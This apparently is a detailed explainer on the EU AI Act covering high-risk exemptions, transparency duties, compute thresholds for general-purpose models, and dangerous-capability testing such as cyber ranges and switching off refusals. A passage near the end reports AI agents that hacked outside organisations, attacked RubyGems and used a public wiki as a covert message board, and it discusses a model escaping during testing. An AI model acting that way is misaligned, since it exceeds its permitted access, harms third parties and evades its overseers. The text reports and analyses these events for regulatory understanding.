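A system on the Annex III list can still escape the high-risk category. Article 6(3) exempts it if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision-making. Four kinds of task qualify:

- **A narrow procedural task.** Recital 53 of the Act mentions detecting duplicates among a large number of applications.
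- **Improving the result of work that a person has already completed**, for example by polishing the wording of a finished document.
- **Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them.** A school might check whether a teacher's marks differ from that teacher's usual pattern, as long as the system doesn't replace or influence the earlier marking without proper human review.
- **A preparatory task**, such as translating documents that an official will later assess.

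"Preparatory" is probably the easiest of these to interpret too broadly, because ranking candidates also happens before anyone decides whom to hire. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Draft guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026) that whether a task is preparatory depends on how close it is to the final decision. An official given a translated certificate still has the whole assessment to do, but cutting 500 candidates to a shortlist of ten settles most of the hiring decision.

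Under the Act, the exemption applies where "any" of the four conditions is met, which most naturally means one is enough. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) says only that a provider in this position "might be able to" exempt its system, and adds that providers should interpret the conditions narrowly. The difference matters for a system whose task is simple but whose output has serious consequences.

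A system can be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. The Commission, as quoted by Data Protection Report, rules out exempting a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, likewise tells employers that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences a person's decision. This is sensible, since a recruiter who approves 200 rankings a day does little checking. Human involvement can still serve as evidence that a task is procedural or preparatory.

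A system on the Annex III list that profiles people can't qualify for the exemption and is always high-risk, however small its role. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, health, reliability or behaviour. One of the European Commission's employment examples is a background checker that combines an applicant's employment history, social network history and other records into a risk score. This evaluates the applicant's reliability, so it would be hard to argue that it isn't profiling. The same is true of most tools that assess candidates. The law firm McCann FitzGerald concludes in its *Employment Spotlight* that the exemption offers employers "limited relief", though it sees more room for tools that have a purely logistical or informational function and don't shape outcomes.

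The provider decides whether the exemption applies. It must document its assessment before putting the system on the market, register the system in an EU database, and hand over the assessment if an authority requests it. The Omnibus removed the requirement to summarize the grounds for claiming the exemption in the database entry, so outsiders can see which condition a provider relies on but not why it thinks the system meets that condition.

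### A tool that sorts job applications by language

Suppose an employer in Brussels receives applications in English, French and German. It buys a tool that detects the language of each one and forwards it to a recruiter who reads that language. The recruiters read everything they receive.

The tool is an AI system because it uses a trained model to recognise languages. Article 5 doesn't ban it, and it isn't part of a regulated product. Annex III includes systems that analyse and filter job applications, and this tool analyses them at least in a basic sense. A cautious provider would treat the tool as listed and consider whether the exemption applies.

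The best argument for exempting the tool is that it performs a narrow procedural task. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), a law firm's guide, reports that the Commission's draft examples of such tasks include structuring data and sorting documents into set classes. The tool does little more than that. If it sends a French application to the German-speaking recruiter by mistake, the recruiter can forward it, and the applicant loses perhaps a day. The tool also labels the document rather than evaluating the applicant, so it probably isn't profiling. As described, it should qualify for the exemption.

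The tool would become high-risk if it also estimated how well each applicant writes German, because evaluating a personal ability is profiling. This holds even if the recruiters ignore the estimate. The tool would also become high-risk if the provider sold it as part of a larger product that ranks candidates. According to Freshfields, a provider has to assess a system as a whole, so it can't avoid the high-risk category by splitting the system into harmless pieces.

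Now suppose that the employer has no recruiter who reads French, and the French applications go into a folder that nobody opens. The software works as before, but anyone whose application it labels as French now has no chance of the job. A provider could argue that recognising a language is still a narrow procedural task and that meeting one condition is enough for the exemption. This argument is weak if the provider designed or advertised the tool for discarding applications, because its intended purpose is then to filter them, a use that Annex III lists. The European Commission similarly considers that a system matching jobseekers with vacancies doesn't qualify for the exemption, because its recommendations directly affect which candidates employers see.

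If the provider's instructions say that someone must read every application, an employer who leaves some unread has departed from the intended purpose. The provider's classification may then be correct even though the tool does harm in practice. An auditor would have to visit the employer to find the unread applications, because the provider's file would not show them.

The classification is doubtful in an intermediate case, where the employer has one French-speaking recruiter who works one day a week. French applicants then wait longer, and some jobs are filled before anyone reads their applications. Whether the tool "materially influences" the outcome depends on how long they wait and how often they miss out on a job as a result. The provider is unlikely to know either figure.

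### Transparency duties

Article 50 may still apply to a tool that is exempt or was never on the list. A chatbot's provider must ensure that people know they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious from the context, as the legal note in Glenbrook's *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations* explains. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026) describes two further duties. Providers of systems that generate content must mark it in a form that software can detect, and deployers must tell people when they are seeing a deepfake or certain AI-generated texts on matters of public interest. Article 50 also covers emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, which sorts people into groups by their physical features.

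The delivery chatbot is the typical "limited risk" system. It must disclose that it is an AI, but it carries no high-risk duties. High-risk systems can have transparency duties too. If the CV tool interviews applicants by chat, it is high-risk because it evaluates them, and it must also make clear that no human is asking the questions. Similarly, the call centre that analyses its customers' emotions uses a high-risk system and has to inform the customers. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) notes that the Commission's final guidelines specifically address cases where several transparency duties apply to one system. A provider who stops at the first matching level of the pyramid can therefore miss some of its duties.

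The lowest level, minimal risk, is the name for systems that none of the other rules cover. The Act has no test for it. The coding agent, as a system, largely falls into this level, although it can delete a company's customer records.

### How often the answer is unclear

Doubtful cases like the language sorter appear to be common. In *AI Act* (2023), appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI, assessed 106 systems from company departments such as marketing, production and human resources while the law was still a draft. It rated 18% of the systems high-risk and 42% low-risk, and could not classify the remaining 40%. If every unclear system turned out to be high-risk, the high-risk share would be 58%.

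In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission assumed that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. Even appliedAI's minimum is above that range, and its maximum is almost four times the upper end.

These figures don't show that 40% of systems are unclear under the law as it stands. The appliedAI Institute for Europe lists several limits in its *Risk Classification Database*. The systems came mainly from industry, with a bias towards Germany and the EU, and missing information about some of them contributed to the unclear results. A provider would probably be missing less information, since it knows its own product better than researchers do. The analysis also left out the Article 6(3) exemption, which could move some systems out of the high-risk category. But the exemption could equally create new doubts, because "narrow" and "preparatory" are matters of judgement.

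The same institute, appliedAI Institute for Europe, carried out a larger study, *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, after the Act had entered into force. It covered 628 German AI start-ups and could not conclusively classify 69 of them (11%). Of the other 559, 142 (25.4%) were high-risk, 147 (26.3%) had transparency duties and 270 (48.3%) were low-risk. None had a banned use. The high-risk share of all 628 would be about 23% if every unclear start-up were low-risk and about 34% if every one were high-risk, a much narrower range than in 2023.

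The final law may be clearer than the draft, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to show that it is. The newer study combined legal expertise with classification by a language model and manual checks, and a language model will usually classify a system even where a lawyer would hesitate. It also classified only the riskiest use of each start-up, which raises the high-risk share compared with a count of all their systems. Both studies suggest that the Commission's original estimate was too low, but neither drew its sample from all AI systems in the EU.

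When it is unclear whether a system is high-risk, the provider makes the first decision. It can ask the Commission's AI Act Service Desk or a national authority for advice, but it has an incentive to decide that the system isn't high-risk, because that saves it a great deal of work. With 11% of cases unclear, this incentive could affect a considerable number of systems.

### The guidelines and the timetable in December 2026

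The Commission was supposed to reduce this uncertainty with guidelines and practical examples by 2 February 2026. It missed the deadline and published a draft on 19 May. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a software vendor's guide, the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised the final version by the end of the year. As of early December, the Commission seems to have published only the draft.

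Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow the Commission's approach, and Secure Privacy advises any provider that disagrees with it to keep a file explaining why.

The Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, gave providers more time. Its dates and the older ones that still apply are as follows.

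| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| First eight bans in Article 5 | 2 February 2025 |
| Transparency duties in Article 50 | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
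| High-risk duties for products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

In December 2026, the bans and the transparency duties apply, but the high-risk duties do not. The provider of the CV tool has another year to prepare. Some providers may never have to comply, because under Article 111(2) the high-risk duties apply to systems already on the market by the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. According to the Omnibus, one unit on the market is enough to qualify a whole type and model for this exemption. If a provider sells the first copy of its CV tool in November 2027 and leaves the design essentially unchanged, it can keep selling the tool to private employers indefinitely without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

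### Arguments for and against the delay

The main argument for the delay is that companies could not reasonably prepare without knowing what compliance meant. The Act's requirements are general, and technical standards are supposed to translate them into specific steps. A company that follows an official EU standard can presume that it complies. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed their first deadline in April 2025 and an extended one in August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. Under the original date, the duties for hiring tools would have started two months before the first standard came out.

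EU lawmakers add that many member states were slow to set up the authorities that will supervise the Act, and that starting on time would have raised costs without good reason. Another worry was that authorities without common standards or guidelines could easily treat the same CV tool differently in different countries. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that more than 110 EU-based companies also lobbied for a two-year pause, and that the Commission's lateness with the guidelines helped speed the Omnibus through.

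The delay, however, leaves people exposed to systems that lawmakers have already judged risky. If a biased tool rejects someone's application in 2027, that person can still rely on discrimination and data protection law. But the European Commission calls existing law insufficient for the specific problems of AI, partly because people often can't find out why a system made a decision. The delay also penalises companies that prepared on time, and may lead others to expect an extension if they miss a deadline.

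The lack of standards is also a weaker argument for delay than it first appears. Standards make compliance easier to prove, but the Act doesn't require companies to use them, and a provider can test a CV tool for bias or keep records of its decisions without them. The shortage of notified bodies doesn't hold up most uses in Annex III either, since only biometric systems in that list may need one. The shortage is a better reason for delaying the rules on products such as medical devices, where outside assessment is common.

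Some postponement was probably sensible, because the Commission published draft guidelines only ten weeks before the original date. The lasting exemption for older systems in Article 111(2) is harder to defend. Combined with the 16-month delay, it gives providers more time to release systems that may never have to meet the requirements. It also gives them a reason to avoid major redesigns afterwards, including ones that would make a hiring tool fairer.

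## Classifying a general-purpose model under the EU AI Act

Most of the EU AI Act's rules for AI systems do not apply to the coding agent, but the developer of the model inside it may have duties under a separate chapter on general-purpose models.

### Why models have their own rules

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act sorted AI by risk and had no chapter on general-purpose models. These models have no single purpose by which to classify them. Lawmakers could have treated every one as high-risk because someone might use it to rank job applicants, but its developer would then have had to assess thousands of uses it couldn't foresee. They could instead have regulated only the finished products, but a company that built a CV tool on a bought model would then be responsible for faults it could neither examine nor repair. Nobody would have to check the model for dangers that don't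 depend on a particular product, such as an ability to help with cyberattacks.

In December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the member states' governments wanted to apply some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that people could use for high-risk purposes, and to let the Commission work out the details. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed requirements for the models themselves, whatever people used them for. France, Germany and Italy objected that November and called for codes of conduct instead of binding rules, partly to protect European developers.

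The compromise of December 2023 sorts general-purpose models into two levels. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, though open-source models are exempt from most of the documentation. If the model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks, and the open-source exemption does not apply. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that can spread at scale through the products built on them. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or its effects on matters such as public health and security.

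A product can fall under both sets of rules, because the system and the model are classified separately. The CV tool is high-risk even if it runs on a small model. A model can pose systemic risk even if its developer sells it only inside a chatbot that recommends films.

### Deciding whether a model is general-purpose

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of systems. It doesn't specify how many tasks count as a wide range. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) use training compute as the main indicator. A model probably qualifies if its developer used more than 10^23 FLOP to train it and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

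The Commission set the threshold at 10^23 FLOP because developers typically use about that much compute to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. The eight models it examined varied considerably, however. One with 600 million parameters exceeded the threshold at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, while one with 3.8 billion fell below it at 7.5 × 10^22. The smaller model's developer had trained it on about eleven times as much text.

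The indicator can also misclassify a model, in which case the definition prevails. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech generates text and is well above the compute threshold, but it isn't general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. In exceptional cases, a model below the threshold can qualify if it performs a wide range of tasks. The European Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for generality, but defends using it because providers, including small ones, can check it easily.

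This first category is large. When the guidelines came out, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might exceed that level, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

### Estimating training compute

For most large language models, a provider can estimate training compute with a short formula:

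*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

*C* is the compute in FLOP, *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens (words and fragments of words). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more.

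| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Likely category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^22 | Not general-purpose |
| 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | General-purpose |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | General-purpose |
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | General-purpose, presumed to pose systemic risk |

The last row describes Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares the formula's result for this model with a more detailed calculation, which gave 4.06 × 10^25. The difference is too small to affect the classification. The 70-billion-parameter model is also safely below the 10^25 threshold, since its developer would have to train it on about 24 trillion tokens to reach it.

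A provider can instead estimate total operations from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Meta used 16,384 chips, each capable of nearly 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, a typical figure, they would have needed about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, and Erben and colleagues count only these active parameters in the formula. For a model that has 400 billion parameters, uses 40 billion per token, and trains on 15 trillion tokens, the correct estimate is 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the systemic-risk threshold. Counting all 400 billion would give a figure ten times higher and wrongly place the model above the threshold.

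The provider also has to decide which computation to count towards the systemic-risk threshold. The European Commission generally wants providers to count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a provider generates 100 training examples with another model, keeps the best ten and doesn't publish them, it must count the computation for all 100. It can leave out the computation used for safety tests, failed experiments and training a larger model from which the new one learned.

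The provider may choose either estimation method, as long as it believes the result is accurate to within 30%. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 FLOP threshold, and still be within the permitted error. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods in 23 cases and found that the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, enough to put the same model above the threshold by one method and below it by the other. They recommend that regulators require both estimates and combine them.

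### High-impact capabilities and the duty to notify

Article 51 puts a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission expects the level that counts as high-impact to rise as the most advanced models improve.

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 52(1), reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition, or after it becomes known that it will. Providers normally know before training starts that a model will meet it. The law firm Pinsent Masons cites the Act's reasoning that training takes considerable planning and that developers allocate computing resources in advance.

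A provider whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep tracking training compute, because later training it does on the model counts toward the same total. The 70-billion-parameter model would cross the threshold if its developer added another 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 8.8 trillion more training tokens.

The European Commission interprets the duty to notify more narrowly than the systemic-risk category itself. For now, a provider only has to notify the Commission if its model passes 10^25 FLOP or results from a sufficiently large modification of a model that already has high-impact capabilities. If a developer used a very efficient method to match the best models with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, its model would immediately belong in the systemic-risk category. The developer would have all the other duties that come with the category, but wouldn't have to notify the Commission.

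### Contesting the presumption

A provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold can argue, in its notification, that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The most promising argument is that the model isn't among the most advanced. For example, the provider might have used 2 × 10^25 FLOP inefficiently and produced a model that performs far below the best ones. It would have to support this with test results, or with forecasts if training isn't finished. The burden of proof is on the provider, and the European Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold.

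Safeguards don't help a provider argue that its model falls outside the systemic-risk category. If a model can explain how to attack a power grid but refuses to do so, the Commission still considers it a model with systemic risk, and counts the refusals as one way of reducing that risk. This is the right approach for a capability tier because someone may get past the safeguards, and if they were enough to remove a model from the category, the provider would no longer have to keep testing whether they work.

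The provider must meet the duties while it waits for the Commission's answer. If the Commission accepts the provider's argument, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must then notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

### Designation under Annex XIII

The Commission can also put a model in the category by decision, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It has to conclude that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to high-impact capabilities, with regard to the criteria in Annex XIII:

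- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy, its access to tools and its ability to learn new tasks
- the model's reach among businesses, with high impact presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU
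- the number of registered end users.

The tier depends on a model's reach as well as its capability. A mediocre model that thousands of European businesses rely on could qualify, because a fault in it would appear in all their products at once.

Annex XIII assigns no weights to its criteria and doesn't require a model to meet a minimum number of them. *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, notes that the Commission chose not to give an exhaustive method for determining systemic risk. The Commission can therefore respond to a model that nobody anticipated, but developers of models below the compute threshold will find it hard to predict whether the Commission will designate them as having systemic risk.

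The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and again six months after each refusal.

### Companies that modify someone else's model

Many companies fine-tune a model they bought, meaning they train it further. The Act doesn't specify when this makes them the provider of a new model. The European Commission considers them one only if the fine-tuning significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator is whether the fine-tuning took more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

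When the number of parameters stays the same, a third of the compute generally means a third of the tokens, or 5.2 trillion for the 405-billion-parameter model. If the company in the example fine-tunes this model for its coding agent on a billion tokens of its own code, it uses about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, or 1/15,600 of the original training compute. This is below a third, so the company doesn't become the model's provider. If it exceeded a third, the Act would presume that the modified model also had high-impact capabilities, and the company would have to notify the Commission.

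If a company neither knows nor can estimate how much compute the original model took, the Commission substitutes a limit of a third of 10^25 FLOP for an original with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. The second figure can be much lower than the real limit, which for the 70-billion-parameter model is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or 5 trillion tokens. A company that knows how many parameters the model has, but not how the original developer trained it, would reach the substitute limit after about 79 billion tokens. Its legal position would then depend largely on how much that developer had disclosed.

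The European Commission recognises that few modifications currently reach a third of the original model's training compute, and calls the rule forward-looking. Much smaller modifications can have large effects. In a case that Erben and colleagues cite, further training with about 2% of the original compute raised a small model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 45% to 68%. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards with little compute. Because the one-third rule is only an indicator, the Commission could still treat whoever does this as a provider, but a company that checks only the compute fraction would conclude that it has no provider obligations.

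### Where compute and capability diverge

Compute became a stand-in for capability because, for years, developers improved models mainly by making them larger and training them on more data. Erben and colleagues show that models trained with more compute predict text better and tend to perform better on average across many tasks. Compute predicts performance on individual tasks much less reliably, and a regulator may care most about one ability, such as finding security holes. Erben and colleagues also acknowledge that the link between compute and capability has weakened for several reasons.

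One is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. This makes training compute harder to count, because generating the attempts can take far more computation than learning from them. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, used about 540 times as much computation to choose each practice move as to learn from it. Applying the 6*PD* formula only to the data used for learning would leave out nearly all of that computation. Reinforcement learning can also add a lot of ability for the compute it uses. The developer of DeepSeek-R1 used about 20% of the model's compute on training after the initial phase, and Erben and colleagues consider the improvement in reasoning disproportionately large, though they caution that this is a single case.

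Distillation creates a wider gap. A small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher", and the student's provider doesn't have to count the teacher's training. Suppose a student with 8 billion parameters trains on 15 trillion tokens, one trillion of which the 405-billion-parameter model generated privately. Training the student takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP and generating the text takes another 8.1 × 10^23. The total is about 15% of the systemic-risk threshold, although the student learned partly from a model trained with almost four times the threshold. Counting the teacher's training would be worse, because every small model distilled from a large one would then exceed the threshold, including models that could barely hold a conversation.

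The threshold also excludes computation at the time of use. "Reasoning" models, such as OpenAI's o1, work through a problem at length before they answer, and they usually do better on hard problems with more time. A customer who pays for an hour of computation may get results that the same model can't produce in ten seconds. The model's training compute is the same in both cases, so the extra computation doesn't affect whether the presumption applies.

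More efficient training also makes models below a fixed compute threshold more capable, and training compute has grown so fast that many unremarkable models end up above it. Erben and colleagues estimate that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, a threshold that only the largest model reaches will equal a tenth of the largest model's compute about a year and a half later.

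### Whether to raise or lower the threshold

A threshold meant to catch every model with a given dangerous ability should fall as training becomes more efficient, but one meant to find the most advanced models at any given time should rise as developers spend more.

Erben and colleagues prefer the second purpose and recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, so that regulators can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They also suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year. They projected that between 25 and 2,007 models would have crossed 10^25 FLOP at various dates up to August 2026. That range is too wide to be much use for planning, but even a few hundred models would be too many to examine thoroughly.

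Erben and colleagues' proposal to raise the threshold fits the Act's wording, since the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. It is less suited to preventing harm, because Llama 3.1 405B would drop below the new threshold while remaining just as capable. They reply that society adapts, for instance when defenders start using AI too. That may be true of software, where a company can fix a security hole in days, but protection against a new pathogen could take much longer. Raising the threshold is therefore reasonable only if the Commission uses its power to designate dangerous models below it.

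### The case for compute as a first filter

The main argument for the threshold is that a developer can calculate *P* × *D* from its plans and tell the regulator before there is a model to test. Outsiders can partly check the figure from the number of chips a company has and how long it used them, without seeing the model's design. Because compute is expensive, the threshold mostly affects companies that can afford the additional duties. Erben and colleagues conclude that other measures do worse on these points.

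The other argument is that a first filter doesn't have to be accurate if someone corrects its mistakes. A provider can contest the presumption if its model is less capable than expected from its compute, and the Commission can designate a model that is more capable than expected.

Classification errors are easier to correct when a model is wrongly above the compute threshold than when it is wrongly below it. A provider whose model is wrongly above the threshold has the evidence to contest the classification and a strong incentive to do so. The provider of a dangerous model below the threshold has a strong incentive not to report it, so the Commission or the scientific panel must notice the model, obtain evidence about it and make a case. A low compute figure is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

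### The position in December 2026

The systemic-risk threshold is still 10^25 FLOP in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which reproduces the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, after the Digital Omnibus. The Commission can change the figure and add benchmarks by delegated act, without a new law, but it doesn't appear to have done so.

The Commission has requested research that could support a change. From September 2024 to June 2025, its Joint Research Centre ran a pool of 15 outside experts, who produced six studies. Besides the study on compute, they cover methods for identifying high-impact capabilities, the use of safety benchmarks, and reach as a criterion. Another proposes treating a modified model as new when its behaviour changes, which would address the main weakness of the one-third rule. The studies express their authors' views and don't bind the Commission.

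Outsiders cannot easily tell which models are in the systemic-risk category. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) mentioned only "a handful of companies" as developers of such models. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but no list of notified or designated models seems to be public. This also inconveniences companies that modify models, because when the original model's compute is unknown, the substitute limit depends on whether that model poses systemic risk.

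The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models placed on the market before that date, such as Llama 3.1 405B, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has only been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also evaluate models itself through its AI Office.

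The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 providers received one, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. Most had not been in informal contact with the office, so a request doesn't mean that the Commission suspects a violation. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers.

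A harder test followed in September, after OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. OpenAI filed an incident report with the Commission, and researchers then published details of an earlier attack by OpenAI's agents on RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Cornelißen quotes a Commission spokesman as warning that the Commission could withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

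The investigation has raised doubts about whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A company could argue that this exclusion applies to an unreleased model under test, regardless of how much compute went into it.

*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies that a model they never release publicly may still fall under the Act. The European Commission treats a model as being on the market if its developer uses it internally for processes that are essential to a product or that affect people's rights. It also counts everything a provider develops from one large initial training run as the same model, so a test version of a model already on the market is probably covered. A new model that has run only in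 the developer's own tests is difficult to classify, even if it is more capable than anything on the market.

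## Grading a general-purpose model by testing its capabilities

Training compute gives only a rough idea of what a model can do, so sorting models by capability requires testing them. The tester usually starts with a kind of harm, such as cyberattacks, and sets a threshold for how capable a model would have to be to make that harm much worse. The tester then builds tests for that capability, gets the model's best performance on them, and assigns a tier by comparing the results with the threshold. In most cases the tester is the company that built the model.

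### Choosing a harm and defining a threshold

The largest developers test mainly for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. They also test whether a model can do AI research, because a model that speeds up the development of its successors could make the other dangers arrive sooner.

This choice limits what the grade can measure. The coding agent in the earlier examples destroys customer data by mistake once in 100,000 tasks. A test of hacking skill measures how well a model can attack, so the model could get a low grade for cybersecurity and still make mistakes like this.

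The threshold has to describe an ability in words before anyone can test for it, and those words can be hard to apply. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for grading its models, the highest grade for cybersecurity is "Critical". A model reaches it if it can find unknown security holes and write working attacks on them, at all levels of severity and in many hardened real-world critical systems, without human help. A model also reaches it if it can devise a novel strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. Two testers could agree on everything a model did and still disagree about whether the targets were "hardened" or the strategy "novel".

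Anthropic clarified one of its thresholds about five weeks after publishing it. The threshold concerned AI that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. Readers had pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve or doubling the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic chose the first meaning. The two meanings differ because if researchers work twice as fast but have the same number of chips for their experiments, capabilities may improve much less than twice as fast.

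A developer can also change a threshold. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to match more closely the threat it had in mind. Such changes can be justified, since companies wrote their first thresholds with little experience of using them. But they make grades from different years harder to compare, and outsiders have reason to be suspicious when a company changes a threshold that its own models are approaching.

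### Building the tests

Short exercises take the fewest resources to run. In a typical cybersecurity exercise, the model must break into a single program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that no model could complete its expert-level exercises before April 2025, and that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview later succeeded 73% of the time. But a real attack may involve dozens of steps on several computers, and a model that can do each step may still fail to connect them.

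AISI therefore built "cyber ranges", simulated networks for a model to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control of a company's network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten. A tester could report the same performance as 30% or 69%, depending on whether partial progress counts.

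Ten attempts also leave a lot to chance. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in six of ten attempts, up from three for the earlier version, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. If two equally good versions succeeded nine times between them, the newer one would be at least this far ahead by luck nearly one time in five.

Longer tests are more realistic but expensive to build and run. To measure how long people need for the same tasks, testers also have to pay experts. If two experts each completed 40 tasks of 30 hours, they would do 2,400 hours of skilled work, more than one full-time employee does in a year.

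### Drawing out the model's ability

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test. A low score alone doesn't show that a model lacks an ability, because the model may instead have had no suitable tools, run out of time or refused to help.

Even an experienced developer can get this wrong. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, including chain-of-thought prompting (having the model write out its reasoning before it answers) and best-of-N (keeping the best of several attempts). Anthropic thought it unlikely that these omissions had led it to substantially underestimate its models' capabilities.

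Repeated attempts can change a result a great deal. If a model succeeds with probability *p* each time, independently, its chance of succeeding at least once in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A model that succeeds at a task in 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Which figure is relevant depends on the harm. An attacker looking for a security flaw in software on their own computer can fail as often as they like, but the single-attempt figure is more relevant if they are already inside a bank's network, where the first failure may alert the bank.

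Refusals also hide ability, so testers often switch off a model's safeguards. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Testing hacking ability with those safeguards on would mostly measure how often the model refuses. Judging how dangerous the released product is requires measuring both its ability with safeguards off and its refusal rate with them on.

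### Comparing the results with the threshold

Showing that a model has crossed a threshold is easier than showing that it has not, because a model that fails a test, such as breaking into a well-protected network, might have succeeded with better tools. This difficulty hardly mattered when models still failed easy tests. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that confidently ruling out that level of capability was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than the company would like.

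One option is to treat a model as having crossed a capability threshold whenever nobody can show that it hasn't. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that the model's preliminary test results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level. This approach is cautious, but if applied strictly, it would put almost every new model in the top tier once the tests became too easy.

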